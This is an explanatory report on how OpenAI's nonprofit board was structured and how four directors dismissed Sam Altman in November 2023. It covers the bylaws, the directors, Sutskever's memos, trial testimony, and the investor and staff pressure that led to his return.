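# How OpenAI's board changed after November 2023

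## How OpenAI's nonprofit board worked and who sat on it in November 2023

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats, including an AI scientist and an AI policy scholar. Over the following months, corporate and finance executives, a Harvard economist and a retired general joined the board. AI researchers later returned in a more limited role.

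The board could dismiss Sam Altman only because of OpenAI's unusual legal structure. The directors of a charity controlled a business worth around $80 billion and did not answer to its investors.

### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation without shares. Its founding papers are public because it had to file them in California with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The certificate of incorporation irrevocably dedicates the nonprofit's property to its charitable purposes and bars any director, officer or other private person from profiting from its income or assets. The nonprofit still exists and has been called the OpenAI Foundation since a restructuring in October 2025.

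Donations funded OpenAI's first years. The nonprofit raised $130.5 million, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former employees opposed a later plan to restructure the company. OpenAI's leaders had come to think that progress depended on enormous amounts of computing power, which required far more money. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, which could offer stakes to investors and employees but limited their returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower caps in later rounds. Any returns above the cap went to the nonprofit.

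The nonprofit's directors sat at the top of OpenAI's structure. The nonprofit wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, and through it controlled the for-profit business. A holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, employees and investors. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes this structure as it stood in September 2025, shortly before the restructuring. Fortune (2023), whose reporter had seen a structure map from late 2022, listed Microsoft and several venture capital firms among the minority investors. Other accounts put Microsoft's stake in the operating company rather than the holding company. Neither kind of stake came with a vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board.

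WABE's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama* noted in the week of the crisis that Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat. Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out directors they think have blundered. OpenAI's investors could not, as a second article from Fortune (2023) explained, and they knew this when they invested. Everyone who signed OpenAI's paperwork for investors and employees agreed that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came before their own financial stake.

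In 2019, only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in OpenAI at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. By November 2023, according to Fortune, no director could hold a financial interest in the company. Altman described a slightly looser rule to the US Senate that May, in testimony that Not for Private Gain quotes. He said the board "remains majority independent" and that independent directors hold no equity. In this usage, an independent director is one who is not an employee and has no disqualifying financial interest.

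Under Delaware law, the directors of the OpenAI nonprofit owed loyalty and care to the nonprofit, its mission and the public as its beneficiary, according to OpenAI's October 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General. Directors of an ordinary company owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. The nonprofit's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI, OpenAI means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

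The Charter contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but it is harder to determine what this requires of a director in practice. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, asked what loyalty to the corporation could mean given that duty. Loyalty usually means freedom from conflicts of interest, and the firm saw no obvious conflict in Altman's dismissal, unless the directors had acted mainly to entrench themselves. But a director without conflicts may still not know how to weigh humanity's interests against a product launch. The Charter does cover one extreme case, committing OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project with compatible values and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A director could therefore fulfil her duty by voting to honour that commitment, even if doing so wiped out the investors' returns.

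The attorneys general of Delaware and California were responsible for enforcing these duties. Members of the public, the supposed beneficiaries, had no vote. So unless a state sued, only the other directors had formal power over an OpenAI director.

### How a majority could remove a director

Many nonprofits have members who elect the board, much as shareholders do in a company. OpenAI's bylaws, which took effect in January 2016, made the directors the only members, and their membership ended when they left the board. Only members could elect or remove directors, set their number or amend the bylaws, so the directors themselves chose who sat on the board. The certificate of incorporation, however, provides that the corporation has no members.

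Board members could remove a director at any time, with or without cause. They could do this by written consent, without a meeting, if those who signed held as many votes as removal would require at a meeting with every member present. On a board of six, that meant four signatures. No prior notice was required, so the director concerned might learn of the removal only afterwards.

The rules for dismissing a chief executive were slightly different, because a chief executive is an officer, and the board removes officers, not the membership. The same people made up both bodies, but the board could act without a meeting only if every director consented in writing. Otherwise, any two directors could call a special meeting by giving each of the others 48 hours' notice by telephone or electronic message, and a majority of those present could then dismiss the chief executive. The board did not need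 cause for this either.

Altman was both a director and the chief executive, so the two procedures could be used together. Four directors who wanted to dismiss him without warning could first remove him and any ally from the board by signing as members. The four would then be the whole board and could remove him as chief executive by unanimous written consent. This is an inference from the 2016 wording and does not establish which papers the four signed in November 2023.

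The 2016 bylaws allowed at most seven directors, but OpenAI listed eight in March 2019 and had nine at the start of 2023, so the members had very probably amended the bylaws by then. The majority rule seems to have survived. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, compared the bylaws before and after the restructuring of October 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), he found that a simple majority of the nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive until then. Shopifreaks is an e-commerce newsletter and a weak source on its own, but the public-radio report that WABE carried in 2023 described the same unchecked power.

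### The six directors

Three of the six board members had founded OpenAI and worked there, and the other three were outsiders, as The Economist reported at the time in *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*.

The charity's 2017 filing lists Altman and Musk as directors. Musk left the board in February 2018. Greg Brockman, who was chief technology officer in 2019 and president by 2023, chaired the board. He and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, were both directors by March 2019 and jointly signed the announcement of the capped-profit company. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had a direct path to the board because they had helped to start the organisation and stayed to run it.

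Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, was also on the board by March 2019 and was the only outsider running his own company. Tasha McCauley had joined in November 2018. The Mendocino Voice (2026), covering the trial at which lawyers played her recorded testimony, described her as a technology entrepreneur and AI educator, and The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023) listed her as a former chief executive of GeoSim Systems. She recalled being "cautiously optimistic" when she joined.

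The history of Helen Toner's seat begins in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker worried about catastrophic risks from AI, recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. If OpenAI received all of it, the grant made up a bit under a quarter of everything the nonprofit raised from donors. Under a partnership that came with the grant, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

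Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI General Support* (2017) that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", much more than on what the money would buy. The first director known to have joined with a brief for safety therefore did so through a donor's grant. OpenAI had first asked about funds for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal.

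The same page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. The Amodeis left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Karnofsky gave up his board seat in the autumn of 2021, citing the potential conflict with his wife's new company. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, could not establish the exact day Karnofsky left.

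Karnofsky invited Toner to replace him, and Loeber dates her arrival to 8 September 2021. After a degree in chemical engineering in Melbourne, she had worked for him at GiveWell, a charity evaluator he co-founded, and then at Open Philanthropy, where she recommended grants on AI policy. She spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese and working as a research affiliate of an Oxford centre on AI governance. In 2019 she joined Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, and by 2023 she was its director of strategy. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI had been due to run out around 2020, but the seat still went to someone from the same circle.

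Only two of the six directors, Sutskever and Toner, worked mainly on AI or AI policy research, though the board is often remembered as a group of academics. Sutskever was a scientist and a senior employee of the company he was supposed to oversee. Toner was a policy scholar, and the only one of the two who worked at a university. McCauley, an entrepreneur who had ties to research and taught about AI, is a borderline case. D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman were executives.

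The impression of an academic board comes, I would guess, from the vote.

Four of the six directors, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, dismissed Altman. Researchers held two of the six board seats, or three if McCauley is counted as one, and all of them were in this majority.

### From nine directors to six

At the start of 2023, the board included these six along with an investor, a technology executive and a politician. All three of the others left during the year.

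Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was an early backer of OpenAI, and his charitable foundation was among the first investors in the capped-profit company. In March 2023 he announced that he was leaving the board to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since he had also co-founded Inflection AI, the maker of a competing chatbot. *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (Albergotti, 2023) reports that, according to people familiar with the situation, Altman had asked Hoffman to leave and was adamant about it, while Hoffman played down his role at Inflection. If this is right, Altman helped shrink the board that later dismissed him, but the sources are anonymous and the article appeared two days after his dismissal, when many people had reasons to talk.

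Shivon Zilis was an executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. Her starting date on the board is uncertain. OpenAI's March 2019 announcement now lists her as a director, but TechCrunch's report on it that month listed Sue Yoon instead, and Loeber suspects an error in OpenAI's post. While on the board in 2022, Zilis concealed that Musk was the father of her twins, as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported when she testified in his lawsuit. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas and former CIA officer, joined in May 2021 and left in the year he ran for the Republican presidential nomination.

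The board did not fill the empty seats. The directors had been quarrelling for more than a year, partly over whom to appoint, according to New York Times reporting summarised by the software developer Simon Willison (*Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*). Electing a director took a majority of the members voting, and the bylaws provided no way to break a tie, so three of the six directors could block any candidate the other three put forward.

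The departures unintentionally changed the board's mix of expertise. None of the three directors who left was a researcher, so researchers went from two of nine directors to two of six.

The three departures also made it possible for four directors to remove another. Removal by written consent required a majority of the board, which meant five signatures with nine or eight directors and four with seven or six. On the nine-member board, the four who acted in November would have needed a fifth signature from Hoffman, Zilis, Hurd, Brockman or Altman. Two departures were enough to give the four a majority, provided that nobody filled the seats.

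In 2021, according to the same New York Times account, a senior AI scientist and other researchers at OpenAI tried to get the board to push Altman out. They failed and left to form Anthropic. The board was smaller by the autumn of 2023, and its three outside directors needed only one of the three founders to join them to remove Altman. Sutskever did.

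## Why four directors dismissed Sam Altman

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before he voted to do it. He said he had not planned it because it did not seem feasible. He was waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", and departures in 2023 created that majority. He gave this testimony on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

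Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman has produced most of the sworn evidence about the dismissal. In April and May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, heard Altman and Sutskever testify in person and watched recorded testimony from Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023. The jury rejected Musk's claims, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict does not settle whether the directors were right about Altman, because Musk had accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose.

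### What the outside directors did not know

The three outside directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, relied on Altman for most of what they knew about OpenAI. Sutskever believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time, and he saw McCauley at the offices about as often as the board met. He did not talk often with either of them in 2023. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice.

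In May 2024, on the TED AI Show podcast, Toner gave her fullest public account of how this failed. The transcript appears in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. In her best-known example, she said OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board in advance, and the directors learned about it on Twitter. She repeated this under oath, adding that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things", as quoted in Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*.

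Zilis, who was on the board at the time, supported her. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis had no vote of her own to justify, but her ties to Musk mean she is not a neutral witness. "The board" in these accounts must mean the outside directors, since the three founders on the board ran the company that made ChatGPT.

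Toner's next example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. She said that Altman had not told the board he owned it, even though he constantly described himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. If she is right, the directors lacked a fact they needed to apply their own rules on independence. Altman has repeatedly said that he holds no direct equity in OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he confirmed on the witness stand that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run. That interest is separate from the fund, so it neither confirms nor refutes what Toner said.

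She also said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well these worked or what needed to change. She gave no examples in the interview, but other people have described two that fit her account.

Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman briefed the board for many hours and did not mention it. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in the New Yorker in April 2026. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes their investigation at length. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told Farrow and Marantz on the record that the company had more or less ignored the requirement. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's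 lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* also includes the release among the red flags behind the dismissal.

The other case concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced less than two weeks before the dismissal. Murati testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. A memo that Sutskever wrote for the directors appears to describe the same episode, but he had heard the story from Murati, so both accounts depend on her. He never spoke to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman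 had wanted it to.

### Sutskever's memos

The events that led directly to the vote began when Sutskever took his concerns about Altman to Toner. In her testimony, she called this a starting point for the decision (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Sutskever then talked with all three outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

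Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever wanted the directors to know what he knew, and he thought they should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also sent the directors a memo criticizing Brockman, and his lawyers have a copy.

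Press reports give different lengths for this material. The New Yorker referred to about seventy pages on Altman and Brockman, while Sutskever's figure of 52 pages covers the Altman memo alone. The most likely explanation is that the Brockman memo ran to roughly 18 pages, but this remains a guess while that memo is private.

Accounts also differ on how long he spent on the work. Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, a Reuters report on his trial testimony, says he collected evidence for the board for about a year. In his deposition, he said only that he had *considered* removing Altman for at least a year, and that he collected the screenshots after the outside directors asked for them. The deposition account fits better with the rest of his evidence, because for most of that year he had no majority to present a case to.

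Murati supplied most, perhaps all, of the screenshots. They included texts between Brockman and Altman and her written review of Altman. One section of the memo described what Sutskever called subtle retaliation against Murati for giving Altman feedback. Another listed colleagues whom Altman had allegedly played off against each other. That section went back to when Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting those terms.

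Sutskever checked very little of this. He wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he did not ask Lightcap about it. (Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, disputes the New Yorker's account of how Altman left.) The memo also named people the directors might want to interview, but as far as Sutskever knew, nobody on the board discussed interviewing them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not talked to them himself, he said that it had not occurred to him and that he had "fully believed" Murati. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters, and now saw second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

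However, the directors did hear from executives directly. Toner said on the podcast that two executives told the board, mostly in October 2023, that they could not trust Altman. They used the phrase "psychological abuse", said he was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI, and saw no point in giving him feedback because they did not believe he would change. They also sent documents. Toner did not name the executives, but the evidence about the screenshots makes it very likely that one was Murati, and the other was probably Sutskever. Toner complained that the executives had since tried to play down what they told the board.

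The outside directors had more than a dossier to go on, but much of their evidence came from two close colleagues who had long discussed Altman's behaviour with each other. The two colleagues' agreement therefore counts for less than if they had reached the same view separately.

### What the witnesses said under oath

No witness pointed to one decisive act. Toner testified that the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight. McCauley listed "buckets of concerns" that closely matched Toner's: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She said that Altman's behaviour had led to repeated crises and that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) quotes the phrase "toxic culture of lying" from testimony played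 the same day. Toner and McCauley had already used it in The Economist in May 2024, attributing it to senior leaders.

Murati's evidence is harder to classify. She testified that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, that he had at times deceived her, and that he was "creating chaos". (Bloomberg Government applies that phrase to Musk, probably by mistake, since Khaleej Times quotes it among her complaints about Altman.) But she also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification after it dismissed him. She feared OpenAI was about to fall apart. Field, in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, thought Murati's documents mostly made her own story more confusing.

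Her two positions are compatible, because an executive can think her boss dishonest and still expect his sudden removal to do more damage than his staying. But the directors' most important source did not share the conclusion they drew from her evidence, at least once she saw the consequences.

Sutskever voted for the dismissal but regretted it within days and supported Altman's return because he was afraid the company would collapse. He did not take back the accusations. At the trial he confirmed the memo's central charge and said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. This testimony went against his financial interest, because his stake in OpenAI was by then worth about $7 billion, according to Business Standard, and he had said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

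Altman rejected the charge in general terms. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so." When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that.

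Anonymous sources who were on a call between Altman and the board shortly after his dismissal told The New Yorker that the directors had pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception. They said he answered, "I can't change my personality." According to thezvi, Altman does not recall saying this but does not deny it. The remark could be an admission, or it could be exasperation at having just lost his job.

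### The quarrel over "Decoding Intentions"

In October 2023, while the outside directors were hearing from the executives, Toner's think tank at Georgetown, CSET, published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she had co-written for policymakers. *Decoding Intentions* examines how governments and companies can convince others that they will keep their promises about AI. Its answer is the costly signal, which CSET defines in its summary as a statement or action where the sender will lose money, reputation or political standing if they fail to follow through.

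Toner and her co-authors described four ways to send such a signal. A company can tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models. It can sink costs at the start, for instance by building testing facilities. It can accept instalment costs, which it will keep paying, such as ongoing verification of its systems. Or it can take on reducible costs, which it pays up front but may later recover, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

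The trouble came from a case study of companies that release large language models. *Decoding Intentions* said that the launch of ChatGPT appeared to have spurred "frantic corner-cutting", and contrasted this with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. It treated this delay as an instalment cost, which showed that Anthropic's restraint was genuine. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director, had therefore co-written a comparison that favoured a competitor while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI over the data it used to build its products.

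Altman was unhappy about Toner's paper. Sutskever, who remembered it as praising Anthropic, thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a member of OpenAI's board. He talked with Altman about asking Toner to leave and at least once said he was in favour, but a few weeks later he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

Toner says the substance of the paper had nothing to do with the dismissal. What mattered to her was that Altman then "started lying to other board members" to get her off the board. Transformer noted that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal had earlier reported the same thing. She dates this to late October, when the directors were already seriously discussing his dismissal. If her dating is right, the quarrel cannot have started those discussions, and Sutskever's evidence that he had been considering Altman's removal for a year also suggests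 that they had other origins. But the quarrel may well have hardened the directors' view, because they could check what Altman had said about a fellow director by asking one another, whereas they knew most of the executives' stories only second-hand.

OpenAI's lawyers suggested that Toner had a different motive. They asked Sutskever about her link to Open Philanthropy and about Karnofsky's marriage into the family that runs Anthropic. They also raised a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, which the board discussed on the weekend after the dismissal. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the director most supportive of the merger. The talks took place after the vote and ended almost at once, so they are weak evidence of why Toner voted to dismiss Altman.

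### Safety expertise or a judgment of honesty

A director could object to most of what Toner described without understanding AI. She said Altman had launched a major product without telling the board and had not disclosed that he owned a fund named after the company. The GPT-4 Turbo complaint is more closely related to safety, but it also depends on whether Altman told the truth about what the lawyers had said.

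David Schizer, the Columbia law professor, made a similar argument at the trial. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was required. Schizer replied that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. When OpenAI's lawyer objected that he knew nothing about AI technology, Schizer said he did not need that knowledge to judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities. He was a paid witness for Musk's side and was responding to assumed facts, but his point about expertise does not depend on those facts.

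The directors' explanations and the make-up of the majority both suggest that the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. Toner told the Wall Street Journal this in December 2023, as Fortune reported, and she wrote on X that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. D'Angelo, a technology executive with no background in safety research, voted with the others and probably asked for the screenshots.

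Sutskever's scientific standing mattered mainly because it had given him both a job alongside Murati and a board seat. He worked with her every day and could bring her evidence to directors who hardly knew her, as a finance chief with a board seat could also have done.

Concern about safety probably mattered more when the directors had to decide how much dishonesty they could tolerate. In Sutskever's material, The New Yorker's reporters found many incidents that a reader might dismiss individually, such as Altman offering the same job to two people, but no single decisive piece of evidence. Many boards would have tolerated such a chief executive while the company's value was rising so fast. Sutskever, however, concluded that this behaviour did not create an environment "conducive to the creation of a safe AGI", and McCauley testified that the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher.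 A director who believes that the company may build a dangerous technology has more reason to insist that its chief executive tells the truth about safety reviews. D'Angelo voted the same way without being a safety specialist, but he has said far less about his reasons than the others have.

### "Not consistently candid"

On 17 November 2023 the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples.

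Toner has said that the four directors told almost nobody except their lawyers before the vote because they were sure Altman would do everything in his power to undermine the board if he suspected anything. This does not explain why they stayed silent after the announcement, when they had nothing left to hide from him. Toner declined to give details in December 2023, and in May 2024 she said she could not share all the examples.

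The nature of the evidence suggests two likely reasons the board did not publish it. Toner said Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident, and the directors had lost trust in him only after years of such incidents. A short public list would have looked petty, and he could have answered it point by point. The material also came largely from Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. Publishing it would have exposed her at a company where, according to Toner, people feared retaliation from Altman. But Murati herself was asking for a fuller justification, so protecting her cannot be the full explanation.

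Soon after the dismissal, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed it on the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Toner had ties to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. She replied that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company. When she finally gave examples on the podcast, Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, said he was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues". He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale but did not address her claims about ChatGPT, the fund or the safety processes.

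Of the four directors, Sutskever has criticized the process most harshly. He testified that it was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". Toner remembers the directors discussing the decision intensively for several weeks and being very careful about whom they told. Both accounts can be right if the directors spent those weeks on whether to dismiss Altman and very little time on what would happen next. Sutskever had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly either way.

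The directors had also left themselves little they could safely publish. Interviewing the people named in the memo would have risked alerting Altman, although Sutskever did not give this as his reason for not interviewing them. Without those interviews, a detailed public statement would have rested partly on unchecked claims. So when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit that week, the board's public case against Altman still consisted of one sentence about his candour.

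## How three directors lost their seats and who chose their successors

When Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, they also removed Brockman from the board, leaving themselves as its only members. If the old majority rule still applied, adding or removing a director took three of their four votes. Nobody outside the board had a vote, yet by the night of Tuesday 21 November three of the four had agreed to resign.

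### The share sale and the investors

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when Sutskever invited him to a video call and read a short statement saying that he no longer worked at OpenAI. Microsoft learned of the plan only moments beforehand. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked for reasons and got none. Reid Hoffman, who had left OpenAI's board in March and sat on Microsoft's, began calling people to find out whether Altman had committed some clear offence. He told Farrow and Marantz of The New Yorker that he was looking for embezzlement or sexual harassment and "just found nothing". The directors' complaint was about a long pattern of smaller deceptions, which he could not have uncovered in an afternoon of phone calls.

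Employees had money at stake from the first day because OpenAI was close to completing a tender offer, in which employees and other holders sell existing shares to outside investors at a set price. Thrive Capital, Josh Kushner's venture firm, was leading the offer at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale would have let many employees cash out millions of dollars. OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so staff had few other ways to sell them.

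Within hours of the dismissal, according to Farrow and Marantz, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go through only if Altman came back. "We just immediately went to war," Kushner later said. Because Thrive tied the sale to Altman rather than to a credible successor, every employee who hoped to sell shares had a personal reason to want him back. The Information reported that a second possible sale, for early investors, was also at risk. Thrive's offer went ahead after Altman returned.

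Other investors, including Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global, also wanted him back, according to The Information. On Saturday Fortune (2023) relayed a Forbes report, based on anonymous sources, that a group of investors planned to join with Microsoft in threatening to sue and to withhold computing power. The paperwork the investors had signed would have made a lawsuit hard to win, although even a weak lawsuit takes time and money. The threat to withhold computing power was stronger, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for it. However, Forbes described only a plan and did not establish that Microsoft had agreed to take part.

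### A weekend of holding out

Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house. The investor Ron Conway, the Airbnb co-founder Brian Chesky and the crisis-communications specialist Chris Lehane joined him by video and phone, and lawyers worked in a room next to his bedroom. Altman has claimed that he was going to accept the dismissal until others fought back. As thezvi points out, this does not match The New Yorker's account, in which Altman says his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day.

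The directors said almost nothing in public that weekend, but Altman's advisers were vocal. Lehane presented the dismissal as a coup by effective altruists, and Chesky passed criticism of the board to the technology journalist Kara Swisher.

Sutskever was a respected scientist, but OpenAI's other scientists did not side with him. Brockman resigned within hours of the dismissal. Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and the researchers Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor left with him.

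The Verge reported that by Saturday the directors had agreed "in principle" to resign and restore Altman, but then hesitated and missed a 5 p.m. deadline for averting a mass resignation of staff. On Sunday Fortune (2023) carried a Bloomberg report that they still refused to step down formally and were vetting candidates to replace them. They had good reason to delay, because they would lose their only remaining influence if they resigned before agreeing on successors.

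Around this time, the directors met OpenAI's executives. According to Sutskever's deposition, the executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled that she had put it more bluntly.

Her answer is defensible, since the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to the survival of its business. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, though in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. But her answer was a terrible thing to tell people whose jobs and shares depended on the company, especially when the board had not told them what Altman had done.

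The directors also looked for a way to keep OpenAI going without Altman, and that weekend they discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified in a deposition that he was very unhappy about the proposal, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". He did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her, but he remembered a call on which Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited about the idea and raised practical obstacles. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner disputed his account on social media after the deposition became public. According to accounts from the time, Dario Amodei turned the board down.

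A merger with Anthropic would have appealed to the directors because Anthropic's managers could run an AI laboratory and already knew OpenAI. Microsoft may have been one obstacle. According to the New Yorker article that thezvi quotes, Dario Amodei discovered while still at OpenAI that a deal with Microsoft let it block any OpenAI merger. Altman denied at the time that the provision existed and now says he does not remember the exchange. If the provision was still in force in 2023, the directors could not have merged OpenAI with Anthropic without the consent of Microsoft, which wanted Altman back.

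On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Murati, now interim chief executive, was working with Jason Kwon and Brad Lightcap to press for a new board. She also intended to rehire Altman and Brockman, and had discussed it with D'Angelo.

The directors decided to replace her. Two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, reportedly declined the job before Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch, accepted it.

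Text messages shown at the 2026 trial record how Altman learned of the board's decision. He asked Murati whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." She told him that the board wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and she called Shear a "rando twitch guy". Altman asked why the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. Murati hoped Nadella could help undo the decision.

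By appointing Shear, the board got a chief executive who was not working for Altman's return, but it lost more support inside the company. Dozens of employees announced they were resigning. Shear was not a firm ally of the directors either. He said he would open an investigation into the dismissal, and Altman later thanked him for a "key and constructive role" in reaching the settlement.

### Microsoft's offer and the staff letter

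On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) said that morning that the two men "now work for Microsoft". Nadella also offered to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made a mass resignation much easier. Before it, employees who quit in protest faced an uncertain future, though they might have joined the new company that Altman and Brockman were reportedly pitching to investors. With the offer, they could expect a salary, the same managers and access to Microsoft's computing power. Altman seems to have seen the offer as a fallback. In his message to staff on 29 November, he thanked Microsoft's leaders for being ready to welcome everyone "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal".

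Microsoft had its own reasons to make the offer. Nadella testified in 2026 that his company could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing resources from its own AI teams. GeekWire quotes him calling the result "a massive dependency on OpenAI". If OpenAI's staff left for Google or Amazon, Microsoft would lose much of what it had paid for. Hiring them or putting Altman back in charge would protect that investment.

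The same day, employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Altman unless the directors stepped down. The reported count reached 745 of 770 employees, or about 97 percent. Murati eventually signed, and so did Sutskever, who had told Altman three days earlier that he was fired. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that morning that Sutskever said he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal.

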